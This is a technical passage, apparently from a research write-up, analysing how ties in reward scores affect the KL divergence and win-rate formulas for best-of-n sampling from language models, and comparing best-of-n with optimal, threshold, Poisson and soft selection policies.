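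The divergence isn't linear in p, so computing it from the average p would give the wrong answer. If every task had p = 0.831, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99.99% of the time. The observed rate is 92.1%, so the tasks must differ widely, and a task that the model always or never solves has a divergence of zero. For n = 5, the divergence on each task is between 1 and 1.19 times Q − p, whatever p is, so the average over tasks is between 0.090 and 0.107 nats, compared with 0.809 from the KL formula.

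### Three ways to count a tie

With coarse rewards, the win rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. Best-of-4 on the fair coin beats an ordinary answer with probability 0.469 and ties with probability 0.5, so counting each tie as a win, half a win or a loss gives a win rate of 0.969, 0.719 or 0.469.

| Case | Ties as wins | Ties as halves | Ties as losses | n/(n+1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
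| Fair coin, n = 4 | 0.969 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.800 |
| Ten equal levels, n = 10 | 0.951 | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.909 |
| Pass/fail, p = 0.1, n = 16 | 0.981 | 0.857 | 0.733 | 0.941 |
| Same score for every answer, n = 16 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.941 |

The result of Gui and colleagues implies that n/(n+1) always lies between the values in the first and third columns. These values differ by the probability of a tie, so the result narrows the win rate to a small range only when ties are rare.

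Half credit is the most a tie can earn if n/(n+1) is always to be an upper bound on the win rate. When n = 1, two ordinary answers are compared and the formula gives 0.5. If a tie earns c and happens with probability T, the win rate is 0.5 + (c − 0.5) × T, which is above 0.5 whenever c is above one half and ties occur. With a smaller c the bound still holds, but a policy with ties scores below 0.5 against itself, so only half credit both keeps the bound and gives an unchanged policy a score of 0.5.

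Some evaluations discard ties instead. For the coin at n = 4, this gives a win rate of 0.469/0.500 = 0.938, well above n/(n+1) = 0.8. Discarding ties can also make the scoring function look better than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a GPT-5 judge's scores with reference labels for the same answers. The judge agreed with the labels on 67.6% of the pairs that neither side scored as a tie, but on only 55.2% when unresolved ties received half credit.

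Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they compared scoring formats in *The Format is the Filter*. Yes/no verdicts ranked first by τ_b, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that discounts ties, but last by τ_a, another version, and by agreement on the top answer. A selector has to return an answer even when scores tie, so the measures that penalise ties are the relevant ones here.

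### Tie-breaking by length or by a second score

A common way to break ties is to return the shortest tied answer or to ask a second scorer. Such a rule favors some tied answers over others, but we can again rank by reward and then by the tie-breaker, and apply the same expressions to the finer levels. If the combined ranking never ties, the KL formula is exact again.

Neutral tie-breaking has the smallest divergence of any tie-breaking rule. The probability of each level is the same under every rule, and merging answers into levels can't increase a divergence. With p = 0.1 and n = 16, preferring the shortest tied answer raises the divergence from 1.416 to 1.835 nats if lengths never tie. The pass rate and the win rate as judged by pass or fail stay the same.

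Most of the increase in divergence comes from cases where the tie-breaker probably does little good. If it chose the shortest answer only when at least one answer had passed, the divergence would be 1.495 nats. The remaining 0.340 nats come from the 18.5% of cases in which all sixteen answers fail and the user gets an unusually short failing answer. A developer who wants short answers with little added divergence could therefore apply the tie-breaker only to passing answers.

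Tie-breaking sometimes has almost no effect on accuracy. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) uses a score with seven possible values to pick answers to causal-reasoning questions. Candidates often tie for the top score, and the method keeps the first of them. For seven of the eight models tested, always choosing the worst tied candidate instead would have lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. But tied answers can be equally correct and still differ in length or style, so this doesn't show that tie-breaking has equally little effect on the divergence.

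In other cases, the finer ranking is informative. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) selects among generated images with a verifier that answers yes or no. It ranks the images by the probability of the verdict, counted as negative for a no, so a confident yes ranks highest and a confident no lowest. Compared with using the verdict alone, this raised accuracy on an image benchmark from 74.7% to 80.5% for the paper's own verifier, and by 2.5 and 3.5 points for two others. Near-continuous scores also bring the divergence close to the KL formula, so the improvement came with more drift than yes/no selection would cause.

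### How often language-model judges give the same score

Pass/fail scores produce ties for the top score however hard the task is. A single draw has the top score only if it is the only one of the n draws to pass, which has probability n × p × (1−p)^(n−1), where p is the chance that a draw passes. Even at the p that makes ties least likely, the top score is tied 58% of the time with four draws and 62% with sixteen. Gondara and colleagues observed ties for the top score 77–78% of the time when language models gave yes/no verdicts on 15,406 candidate answers.

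Even a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels in the same experiments. If the answers to a single prompt were spread evenly over that many levels, the divergence at n = 64 would be 1.95 to 2.46 nats, compared with the formula's 3.175. These values are probably too high, because a judge's scores differ more between prompts than within them. For Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in scores.

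That judge also scored from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of the pairs of comparable answers to the same prompt, and in a subsample of 500 prompts the top score was tied 99% of the time. On three other datasets, Landesberg measured tie rates between 19% and 37%.

Some judges give many answers scores near the top of the scale, which makes the top level large and the ceiling on the divergence low. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two Qwen3 models gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also reports frequent ties near the top, and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating of the same answer. When a judge's ratings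 vary in this way, the level expression gives the KL divergence for pairs of an answer and its score. Dropping the score cannot increase the divergence, so the expression is still an upper bound for the answers alone.

To apply the expressions to measured ties, we need candidates from a single reference policy, and Landesberg's main dataset mixes several. A pilot with 24 prompts comes closer. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and 69.4% of the pairs tied. The chance that two ordinary answers tie is Σw², so this figure limits the possible level probabilities without determining them. Three possibilities consistent with it are:

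| Scores on each prompt | KL at n = 4 (nats) | Win rate at n = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two levels, the better with probability 0.189 | 0.351 | 0.689 |
| Two levels, the better with probability 0.811 | 0.201 | 0.594 |
| All answers tied on 69.4% of prompts, no ties on the rest | 0.195 | 0.592 |
| The two formulas | 0.636 | 0.800 |

In each case, the KL formula overstates the KL divergence by a factor of at least 1.8. These win rates use the judge's own scores. According to a stronger judge, selection in the pilot achieved only 2.2% of the improvement that perfect selection would have, though 24 prompts are too few for a reliable figure.

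Developers can remove most ties without changing the judge. Kwok and colleagues replaced the most likely mark with the average of all possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. On Terminal-Bench V2, ordinary marks tied in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging sixteen separate evaluations reduced this to 5.5%, and using the weighted average reduced it to zero.

In 100 repeated evaluations of one pair of attempts on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times, gave both the same score 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. Breaking those ties at random would pick the correct attempt 56 times on average. The weighted average picked it 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

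Fewer ties don't always mean better selection. Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini compare all six pairs among four answers, a format that leaves few ties. Selection then achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 26.2% when the same model scored each answer separately. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on data chosen with different scoring formats and could not tell which format was best. Finer scores reliably raise the maximum possible divergence. On the five GPT-5.5 attempts, Kwok and colleagues' verifier raised accuracy by 3.4 points, with a divergence of up to 0.809 nats. A perfect pass/fail check would have raised accuracy by 9.0 points, with a divergence of at most 0.107 nats.

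### Repairing the estimator

When the returned answer's probability is negligible, the estimator d_n from the previous section equals the KL formula, and the loose estimate equals log n. For pass/fail rewards with p = 0.1 and n = 16, the two estimates are therefore 1.835 and 2.773 nats, whichever answer is returned. The true value is 1.416 nats.

The remedy is to use the probability of the winner's whole reward level in d_n. The proof that the average of d_n is an upper bound requires distinct rewards, and levels have distinct rewards by definition. With neutral tie-breaking, the divergence between levels equals the divergence between answers, so the proof still applies. In the example, d_n is 1.756 when the winner passes and 0.105 when it fails, and its average is 1.450.

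| Estimate for p = 0.1, n = 16 | Average over winners (nats) |
|---|---:|
| True KL | 1.416 |
| Loose estimate with correction, level's probability | 1.436 |
| d_n, level's probability | 1.450 |
| Loose estimate, level's probability | 1.728 |
| log(n/k), where k draws share the top reward | 1.813 |
| d_n, single answer's probability (the KL formula) | 1.835 |
| Loose estimate, single answer's probability | 2.773 |

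A model's token probabilities don't give the probability of a level, so we estimate it by counting how many sampled answers fall in that level. The count should come from a separate and preferably larger batch. If we use the same sixteen draws that produced the winner, the corrected estimate averages 1.359 nats, which is below the true value, so it is no longer an upper bound. The estimate log(n/k) avoids this problem because its proof accounts for k being random.

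When the score has only a few levels, we can skip the estimator and put the measured share of each level into the KL formula. The estimator is more convenient when there are many levels, because it needs only the share of the winner's level. Either way, we have to measure the shares separately for each prompt. If half the prompts always pass and the other half always fail, selection changes nothing, but a calculation from the pooled pass rate of 0.5 would give a divergence of up to 0.693 nats.

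## A language model answering short and long prompts

Beirami and colleagues also tested the KL formula on Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, at temperature 1. For prompts with one obvious short answer, the formula already greatly overestimated the divergence at around 20 draws. For prompts that call for long answers, it should be almost exact, as long as different answers seldom receive the same reward.

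### Eight prompts and two rewards

Four of the prompts come from Alpaca, a 2023 collection of instructions for training models to follow requests. Two of these have short, predictable answers. In one, the model has to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question, and in the other it has to name the capital of France. For the remaining two, it has to give the function of a computer motherboard and three tips for staying healthy. The reward was the log-likelihood of the answer under Gemma itself, so the best answer is the one Gemma is most likely to give.

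The other four prompts ask for translations into German and French. The short text is "I want to buy bread" and the long one is a six-sentence abstract of the paper itself. Beirami and colleagues scored the translations by log-likelihood and by negative length, under which the shortest translation wins. The translations are the cleaner comparison because they change the length of the text but keep the task the same.

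For each prompt, the paper plots the KL formula and two versions of d_n, one using the returned answer's probability and one using the top answer's. It calls the second version the "better upper bound". For two of the Alpaca prompts, the two versions lie close together and well below the KL formula. The paper gives the prompt about the capital of France as an example, and the other is presumably the one about rain. The text does not discuss the translation results.

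An error that is visible at n = 20 says something about how often Gemma repeats itself. The KL formula gives 2.046 nats there, and the top answer's probability alone sets a minimum for the error:

| Top answer's probability | True KL at most (nats) | Error of the KL formula at least |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 2.045 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 1.914 | 0.132 |
| 0.3 | 1.198 | 0.847 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.353 |
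| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.940 |

A considerable error from the top answer alone therefore requires Gemma to give that answer at least one time in ten.

### Bounding the top answer's probability

The better upper bound requires the top answer's probability, which Beirami and colleagues bounded using 100 samples. They don't explain how, but it is easy when the reward is log-likelihood, because the model gives the exact probability of every sampled answer. The top answer must be at least as likely as the most likely of these. Since d_n falls as the top answer's probability rises, underestimating that probability gives a higher but still valid upper bound. An unsampled answer can't be more likely than the total probability left over by the distinct sampled answers, so if those add up to 0.97, it can't exceed 0.03.

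The same method can fail when the reward is negative length, because the shortest answer may be rare. Suppose the usual translation has probability 0.9, a shorter one has 0.005, and the rest are longer. 100 samples have a 61% chance of missing the shorter one. If they do, treating the usual translation as the top answer gives a supposed upper bound of 0.105 nats, but the true divergence at n = 100 is 1.48 nats.

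### Whether the paper computed an exact divergence

The captions of the Gemma plots also list an "exact KL divergence", but Beirami and colleagues probably did not compute one. They explain only how they obtained the better upper bound, and they compare the estimator with that bound. They also call estimating the divergence of best-of-n intractable when a model has many possible outcomes. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) likewise says that no efficient exact method exists for language models in general. The captions of the plots for artificial distributions, where the exact value is easy to compute, use the same phrase, so it may have been carried over from them.

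If so, the plots compare two upper bounds, and their agreement is weak evidence for the estimator, because the curves would look much the same even if both bounds were well above the true divergence. The estimator applies the function d_n to the probability of the returned answer, and the better bound applies it to the probability of the top answer. With log-likelihood as the reward, the returned answer is never likelier than the top one, so the estimator is never below the better bound. The two are equal whenever best-of-n returns the top answer, which happens 99.9% of the time at n = 20 if that answer has probability 0.3. For long answers, both probabilities are tiny and both bounds approach the KL formula.

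The missing exact value matters little for the most predictable prompts, because the upper bound is close to zero. An almost exact curve could also have been computed for these prompts, because any sampled answer that is more likely than all the unseen answers combined has a known place in the ranking, so its best-of-n probability can be calculated from Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

### Hand-picked prompts and convenient rewards

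Beirami and colleagues describe the Alpaca prompts as "cherry picked". Four such prompts can show that the formula fails on a real model at an ordinary n, but not how often it fails across the requests a model receives.

Using log-likelihood as the reward also tends to make the formula's error large. In the earlier example, "Paris" has probability 0.9 and ranks highest, so the divergence is at most 0.105 nats. If "Paris" ranked lowest instead, and the other 10% consisted of many rare answers with different rewards, the divergence at n = 20 would be 1.80 nats, and the formula would be only 0.25 nats too high. A learned reward model could rank the common answer anywhere between these extremes, for example if it scores full sentences above single words. Log-likelihood does fit the assumption of distinct rewards well, because it almost never gives two different answers the same score.

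Negative length does not fit that assumption, because length is a whole number and different translations can have the same length. For example, "Ich will Brot kaufen" and "Ich möchte Brot kaufen" are both reasonable translations of the short text, and both have four words. The estimator is still an upper bound on average, because using the probability of one translation instead of the total probability of all translations with the same reward can only raise the estimate.

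The estimate can be much too high. For the long abstract, it equals the KL formula no matter how often lengths tie. If the lengths were spread evenly over 30 values, the formula would be about 0.02 nats too high at n = 20 and 1.3 nats too high at n = 300. The negative-length plots therefore can't be used to determine how large the error is for long translations.

### Repeated answers in other models

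No one seems to have repeated the experiment on another model. Later theoretical papers use the formula as a bound without measuring the gap. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* lists it among its upper bounds, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar use it to bound one term in a proof.

Counts of repeated answers give some idea of what a new experiment would find. *Gemma 2 27B Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) reports one-word answers from a larger model of the same family, also at temperature 1. The answer was "indigo" in 21 of 30 trials when the prompt asked for a colour, and 37 in 9 of 30 when it asked for a number from 1 to 100. *Gemma 3 27B Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the model's successor answered "blue" in all 30 trials and 42 in 29 of 30. If the observed shares are accurate and the most common answer has the highest reward, the divergence for the number question can't exceed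 1.20 nats for Gemma 2 or 0.03 nats for Gemma 3, whatever n is.

Gemma 3 was more repetitive overall than the older Gemma 2, scoring 9 against 32 on a scale where 100 means uniformly random answers. These counts merge small variations in how an answer is written, so exact texts may repeat somewhat less often. One-word questions are also an extreme case, and the counts don't cover essays.

### Choosing a method for a given model

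The tie rate T, the chance that two ordinary answers to the same prompt receive the same reward, is a good first check on the KL formula. 1/T is the number of equally common reward levels that would produce the same tie rate. If the levels are about equally common, the formula is only about 0.04 nats too high at n = 1/T, but the error grows much larger at higher n.

Uneven levels can cause trouble sooner, because a single level may have a probability as high as √T. A safer limit is therefore n = 1/√T. In the second-order estimate for small intervals, a level of probability w adds at most n³w³/24 to the KL gap when n is at least 3. The sum of w³ over all levels is at most T^(3/2), which gives

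KL gap ≲ (n√T)³/24.

This is about 0.04 nats at n = 1/√T and 0.005 nats at half that n. The corresponding estimate for the win-rate gap is (n√T)³/(12n). For a tie rate of 1%, the formulas are safe to use up to n = 10 wherever the ties occur, and up to about n = 100 if the levels are equally common.

Above the safe limit, the tie rate alone can't settle the matter. In each of these cases 25% of pairs tie, and n is 16:

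| Scores | True KL (nats) | True win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half the answers share the lowest score, the rest never tie | 1.835 | 0.941 |
| Four equally common levels | 1.330 | 0.872 |
| Half the answers share the highest score, the rest never tie | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| The two formulas | 1.835 | 0.941 |

Ties among bad answers are harmless here because best-of-16 almost never returns a bad answer. Both formulas can therefore remain accurate even when a scoring function produces many ties by giving zero to every malformed answer.

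For a particular model and reward, the steps are as follows:

1. **Sample.** Take one prompt, draw a batch of m answers with the settings that best-of-n will use, and score them. Published settings are not a safe substitute. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which put short questions to 105 models, warns that providers don't apply a requested temperature uniformly.

2. **Count the ties.** Divide the number of tied pairs by the total number of pairs, m(m−1)/2, to estimate T. Squaring the observed share of each score and adding up the squares gives too high a value, because each answer then counts as tied with itself. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) illustrates how small samples exaggerate concentration. Its measure of how many of the 49 lottery numbers are effectively in use has a typical value of only 38.5 for 26 perfectly random tickets.

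3. **Compare with n.** If n is below 1/√T, use the two formulas. If it is higher, find out which scores tie.

4. **Use the levels if there are few.** With pass/fail results or marks out of ten, put the measured share of each level into the level-by-level expressions.

5. **Use the estimator if there are many.** Run best-of-n repeatedly and average d_n, or the corrected loose estimate, over the winners. Insert the winner's own probability if only identical texts tie, and otherwise the share of its reward level in a separate batch.

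6. **Repeat for other prompts.** Average the divergences and win rates at the end, without pooling the scores.

Ties can be possible even if a batch contains none. If one level has a probability of 4.7% and nothing else ties, 100 answers have a 5% chance of containing no tied pair. A batch of 100 without ties therefore supports the formulas only up to about n = 20. The batch has to grow in proportion to n, so checking n = 1000 this way takes around 4,700 answers.

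The tie rates measured earlier show that the first check can rule out the formulas even at small n. In Landesberg's pilot, 69.4% of pairs tied, so 1/√T is 1.2 and even n = 2 requires the level-by-level calculation. For Gemma 2's numbers, 37 appears nine times, and pairs of 37s alone make up 8.3% of all pairs, so the safe limit is n = 3 even with a reward that gives every number a different score.

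## Win rate against KL divergence: how close best-of-n comes to the optimum

For scores that never tie, eliminating n from the two formulas gives a single curve of win rate against KL divergence. If w = n/(n+1), then n = w/(1−w) and (n−1)/n = 2 − 1/w, so

KL = log[ w/(1−w) ] + 1/w − 2.

Best-of-n reaches a win rate of 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, 0.98 at 2.912 nats and 0.99 at 3.605 nats. At high win rates, each halving of the loss rate adds about 0.69 nats.

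### The best possible curve

Gui and colleagues worked out which policy has the highest win rate at each divergence. Since the win rate is the average percentile rank, this is the usual alignment objective with the rank in place of the reward. Its solution multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c means stronger selection. For continuous rewards, the win rate and divergence are

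w = [ (c−1)e^c + 1 ] / [ c(e^c − 1) ],

KL = c·w − log[ (e^c − 1)/c ].

To see why no policy does better, take any other density g on the ranks, with the same win rate w. Splitting the logarithm of g into two parts gives

KL(g ‖ uniform) = KL(g ‖ exponential policy) + c·w − log[ (e^c − 1)/c ].

The first term on the right is never negative, and the last two together equal the exponential policy's KL divergence. So g's KL divergence is at least that large.

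The table compares best-of-n with this optimum at the same divergence. The last column is for a filter that samples until an answer reaches a fixed score.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Optimal win rate | Threshold filter |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.735 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.850 |
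| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.920 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.979 |

Among whole numbers n, best-of-n falls furthest below the optimum at n = 2, by 0.92 percentage points. If n can be fractional, the largest shortfall is about 0.95 points, near n = 1.8. For large n, the shortfall is roughly 1/(2n³).

Best-of-n is close to the optimal policy because its density, n·u^(n−1), equals n·e^((n−1) log u), and log u is close to u − 1 near the top of the ranking. Best-of-n therefore weights good answers almost exponentially, as the optimal policy does. The two differ mainly at the bottom of the ranking, where the best-of-n density falls to zero. At the same KL divergence as best-of-2, the optimal policy gives the very worst answers about a quarter of their original probability.

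### Sampling until an answer is good enough

Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with the threshold filter, which they call rewind-and-repeat. A filter that accepts a fraction a of ordinary answers has a divergence of log(1/a) and a win rate of 1 − a/2. These values hold even when scores tie, because every accepted answer beats every rejected one, and accepted answers have an average win rate of 0.5 against each other.

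At 0.636 nats, the filter accepts 53% of answers and wins 73.5% of comparisons, while best-of-4 wins 80.0%. At the same large divergence, the filter loses about 36% more often than best-of-n. The filter raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so an answer that barely passes adds as much to the divergence as the best one.

The filter does better for a given average number of draws. With an average of four, it accepts a quarter of answers and has a win rate of 0.875 and a KL divergence of 1.386 nats. Beirami and colleagues therefore recommend it for raising the reward when compute is limited. Its practical drawbacks are that the number of draws has no upper limit and that a fixed score threshold may accept most answers to one prompt and almost none to another.

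Beirami and colleagues use a power series to prove that the earlier estimate from the number of tries M, the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), is unbiased. We can also check this one term at a time. The term 1/j is part of the sum exactly when the first j draws all fail, which happens with probability (1−a)^j. The average is therefore

(1−a) + (1−a)²/2 + (1−a)³/3 + … = log(1/a).

A similar calculation shows that the variance is the same series with j² in place of j. It never exceeds π²/6, so the standard deviation stays below 1.29 nats however strict the threshold is. For a filter that accepts one answer in ten, about 130 accepted answers reduce the standard error to 0.1 nats.

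The estimate also stays unbiased when we average it over prompts with different acceptance rates. Taking the logarithm of the average number of tries instead overestimates the average divergence. For example, suppose half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.02. The average number of tries is 26, whose logarithm is 3.26, but the average divergence is 2.30 nats.

### Discrete answers and a conjecture

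For discrete answers, both formulas are too high. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the true values never give a point above the continuous best-of-n curve. The fair coin is consistent with this:

| n | KL (nats) | Coin's win rate | Best-of-n curve at the same KL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.625 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.719 | 0.758 |
| Large n | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.812 |

However, the coin is a weak test of how close best-of-n comes to the optimum, because a policy on two answers has only one adjustable probability. Every method that favours heads therefore traces the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so best-of-n has to be optimal for this model.

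The slightly higher optimal curve of Gui and colleagues is a proven upper bound on the win rate at each KL divergence. To show this for discrete answers, we give each answer its interval on the line from 0 to 1 and spread the policy's probability for that answer evenly over the interval. The resulting density has the same KL divergence as the policy. Its mean is the average of the interval midpoints, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which equals the win rate with ties counted as one half. No density on the line can lie above the optimal curve, so no policy on discrete answers can either. If different answers share a reward, we can spread the probability over whole reward levels, which keeps the win rate the same and never raises the divergence. The bound also holds for averages over prompts because the curve is concave.

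The conjecture is false, though by a small margin. One counterexample has a poor answer with probability 1/3 and twenty better ones with probability 1/30 each, all with different rewards. With n = 2, best-of-n returns the poor answer with probability 1/9. The divergence is 0.1716 nats and the win rate is 0.6604, which is above the best-of-n curve (0.6568 at that divergence) and below the optimal curve (0.6662).

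The reason is that continuous best-of-2 distinguishes between bad answers, which adds divergence but barely helps it win. Merging the worst share b of a continuous ranking into one answer lowers the divergence by bⁿ times the KL formula and the win rate by only (n−1)/(2(n+1)) × b^(n+1). For small b, the drop in divergence outweighs the drop in win rate, so counterexamples exist for every n of at least 2. Even ten equally likely answers violate the conjecture at n = 2, but only by 0.00004 in the win rate.

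The optimal curve is never more than about 0.0095 above the conjectured one, so the difference matters little in practice. The optimal curve is also far tighter than the bounds that Beirami and colleagues prove, which combine the two formulas with their guarantees on the gaps. For ten equally likely answers and n = 10, their upper bound pairs a win rate of 0.909 with a negative divergence, so it is uninformative. The optimal curve limits the win rate to 0.906, and the true value is 0.901.

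### Three answers, and what "optimal" refers to

Beirami and colleagues also compare the methods on a model with three answers. The paper lists the answers' probabilities, from worst to best, as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and their adjusted ranks as 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95. These don't match, because together they would give the reference policy a win rate of 0.635 against itself instead of 0.5. The ranks fit probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the first two probabilities were probably swapped.

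With the corrected probabilities, best-of-4 and the optimal policy at the same divergence, 0.522 nats, compare as follows:

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.5000 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.7605 |
| Optimal policy | 0.142 | 0.482 | 0.376 | 0.7614 |

The two policies distribute probability differently, but their win rates are almost the same. Beirami and colleagues call the trade-offs "strikingly close". The win rates are still close if the printed probabilities are the right ones, with adjusted ranks of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, although the difference at n = 4 is then larger, 0.717 against 0.724.

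The threshold filter has only two useful settings in the corrected model. Accepting the top two answers gives a win rate of 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.916 nats, and accepting only the best gives 0.95 at 2.303 nats. Best-of-6 has a higher win rate than the first setting, 0.823, at a lower divergence, 0.837 nats.

Best-of-n can be far from optimal if the goal is a high average reward rather than a high win rate, as an example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows. The example has three answers, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.425 nats and an average reward of 0.239, whereas the highest average reward possible at that divergence is 0.318. The win rate of best-of-4 is still within 0.0001 of the optimum. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it can't adjust for the top reward being five times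 the second.

For one kind of reward, best-of-n has the highest average reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, when rewards never tie and n is at least 2, this happens only if the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of log u, where u is the percentile rank. Because log u has no lower limit, such a reward penalises the worst answers very heavily, which fits the way best-of-n almost eliminates them.

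### Random n and softer selection

The small remaining shortfall in win rate comes from the bottom of the ranking, and making n random removes most of it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, with mean μ, and keeps the best. The winner ranks at most u if the first answer does and all the extra ones do too. This has probability u × e^(−μ(1−u)), and differentiating gives the density

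(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u)).

The win rate is the average rank under this density:

1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ².

The divergence also has a closed form, which involves a standard function called the exponential integral, Ei:

KL = log(μ+1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1) × [ Ei(μ+1) − Ei(1) ]/μ.

At the bottom of the ranking, the density is e^(−μ) instead of zero, because sometimes there are no extra draws. In a numerical evaluation by Khalaf and colleagues, the divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above the optimum for the same average reward. They assume unique rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average reward is the win rate. With discrete answers, both closed forms become upper bounds, by the same interval argument as for best-of-n.

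Four ways to reach a win rate of 0.8 with continuous scores show what the improvement costs:

| Method | KL (nats) | Average number of draws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Optimal policy, c = 4.80 | 0.617 | 4.84 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.67 | 0.618 | 4.67 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 4 |
| Threshold filter, a = 0.4 | 0.916 | 2.5 |

The first row assumes that we know each answer's rank u and accept the answer with probability e^(−c(1−u)), drawing again after a rejection. In every row, the average number of draws is also the factor by which the method raises the probability of the very best answers. Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence about 0.02 nats lower than best-of-4, but it needs 17% more draws on average and its response time is unpredictable.

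Soft best-of-n, which picks draw i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/λ), approaches the optimum in a different way. As n grows, it converges to the policy that weights every answer by e^(r/λ). If we use percentile ranks as rewards and set λ to 1/c, this limit is the win-rate optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* assumes a finite set of answers and proves that

KL(limit ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n),

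where V is the variance of e^(r/λ) divided by its squared mean. This divergence measures the distance between the two policies, not the drift from the reference policy. For nearly uniform ranks and c = 4.80, V is about 1.44, so 144 draws are enough to guarantee a distance below 0.01 nats. If all we know is that the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's general bound, sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, requires about 3,000. Both numbers are much larger than the four or five draws that the other methods need, though they are only sufficient conditions. In the limit of ordinary best-of-n, where λ approaches zero, the general bound grows without limit, so it says nothing about how close best-of-n is to the optimum.

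For the drift from the reference policy, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, assumes rewards between 0 and R and proves

KL(soft best-of-n ‖ reference) ≤ log[ n / (1 + (n−1)e^(−R/λ)) ].

This bound is correctly zero when selection is uniform, and it rises to log n for ordinary best-of-n. The KL formula is also an upper bound here. The new bound is lower than the formula only if R/λ is below about 0.99 for n = 4, or below about 3.6 for n = 64.

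### When the reward model makes mistakes

For the optimal curve, wins are measured by the same reward that is used to select the answers. Sriraman and Block instead measure wins by a true reward that isn't available during selection. They describe the reward model's quality by ε, its average error when comparing two ordinary answers. A reversed preference counts as an error of 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as one half.

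Their theorem bounds how far the true win rate of best-of-n can fall below that of any chosen target policy. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

n × ε × log(1/ε) + E_M(target ‖ reference), with M = n/log(1/ε).

The second term, E_M, is the average amount by which the target's probability ratio exceeds M, counting only answers where it does. This term shrinks as n grows because more draws make it easier to find the answers the target favours. The first term grows with n because selection can multiply the probability of a misjudged answer by up to n. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring can improve on the best trade-off between these terms by more than a logarithmic factor. Unlike the upper bound, this lower bound assumes a reference policy without point masses.

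The result supports best-of-n only when n is tuned, and it is too coarse to help choose n. If the reward model misjudges one pair in ten, the first term is 0.69 at n = 3, ignoring the unknown constant. That exceeds 0.5, the most by which a policy that wins at least half the time can fall short. "Optimal" also means something different here, because the theorem compares errors and numbers of draws and places no limit on KL divergence.

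Sriraman and Block propose a variant whose guarantee doesn't deteriorate as the number of draws grows. It draws N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. For large N this is the threshold filter with a = 1/M, so the divergence approaches log M and the win rate by the selecting reward approaches 1 − 1/(2M). The filter raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of M, which limits the damage from misjudged answers. With M = 4, the win rate is 0.875, whereas best-of-n at the same divergence reaches 0.908.

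Softer selection can also reduce this damage. In an experiment in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, a language model with one billion parameters answered adversarial safety prompts, and another model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, best-of-n answers got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

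## Published curves that rely on the formula

Since 2020, researchers have used the KL formula to state how far best-of-n moves a model, usually treating it as exact. The formula is actually an upper bound, so their charts plot best-of-n at too high a KL divergence. The error is tiny for long answers and finely graded rewards, but it can grow when prompts call for short answers or when selection works on a few tokens at a time.

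### From a footnote to an axis

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues give the formula in a footnote and use it only to compare best-of-n with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. At the same average reward, human labelers found the two methods' summaries about equally good, but PPO had moved farther from the original model.

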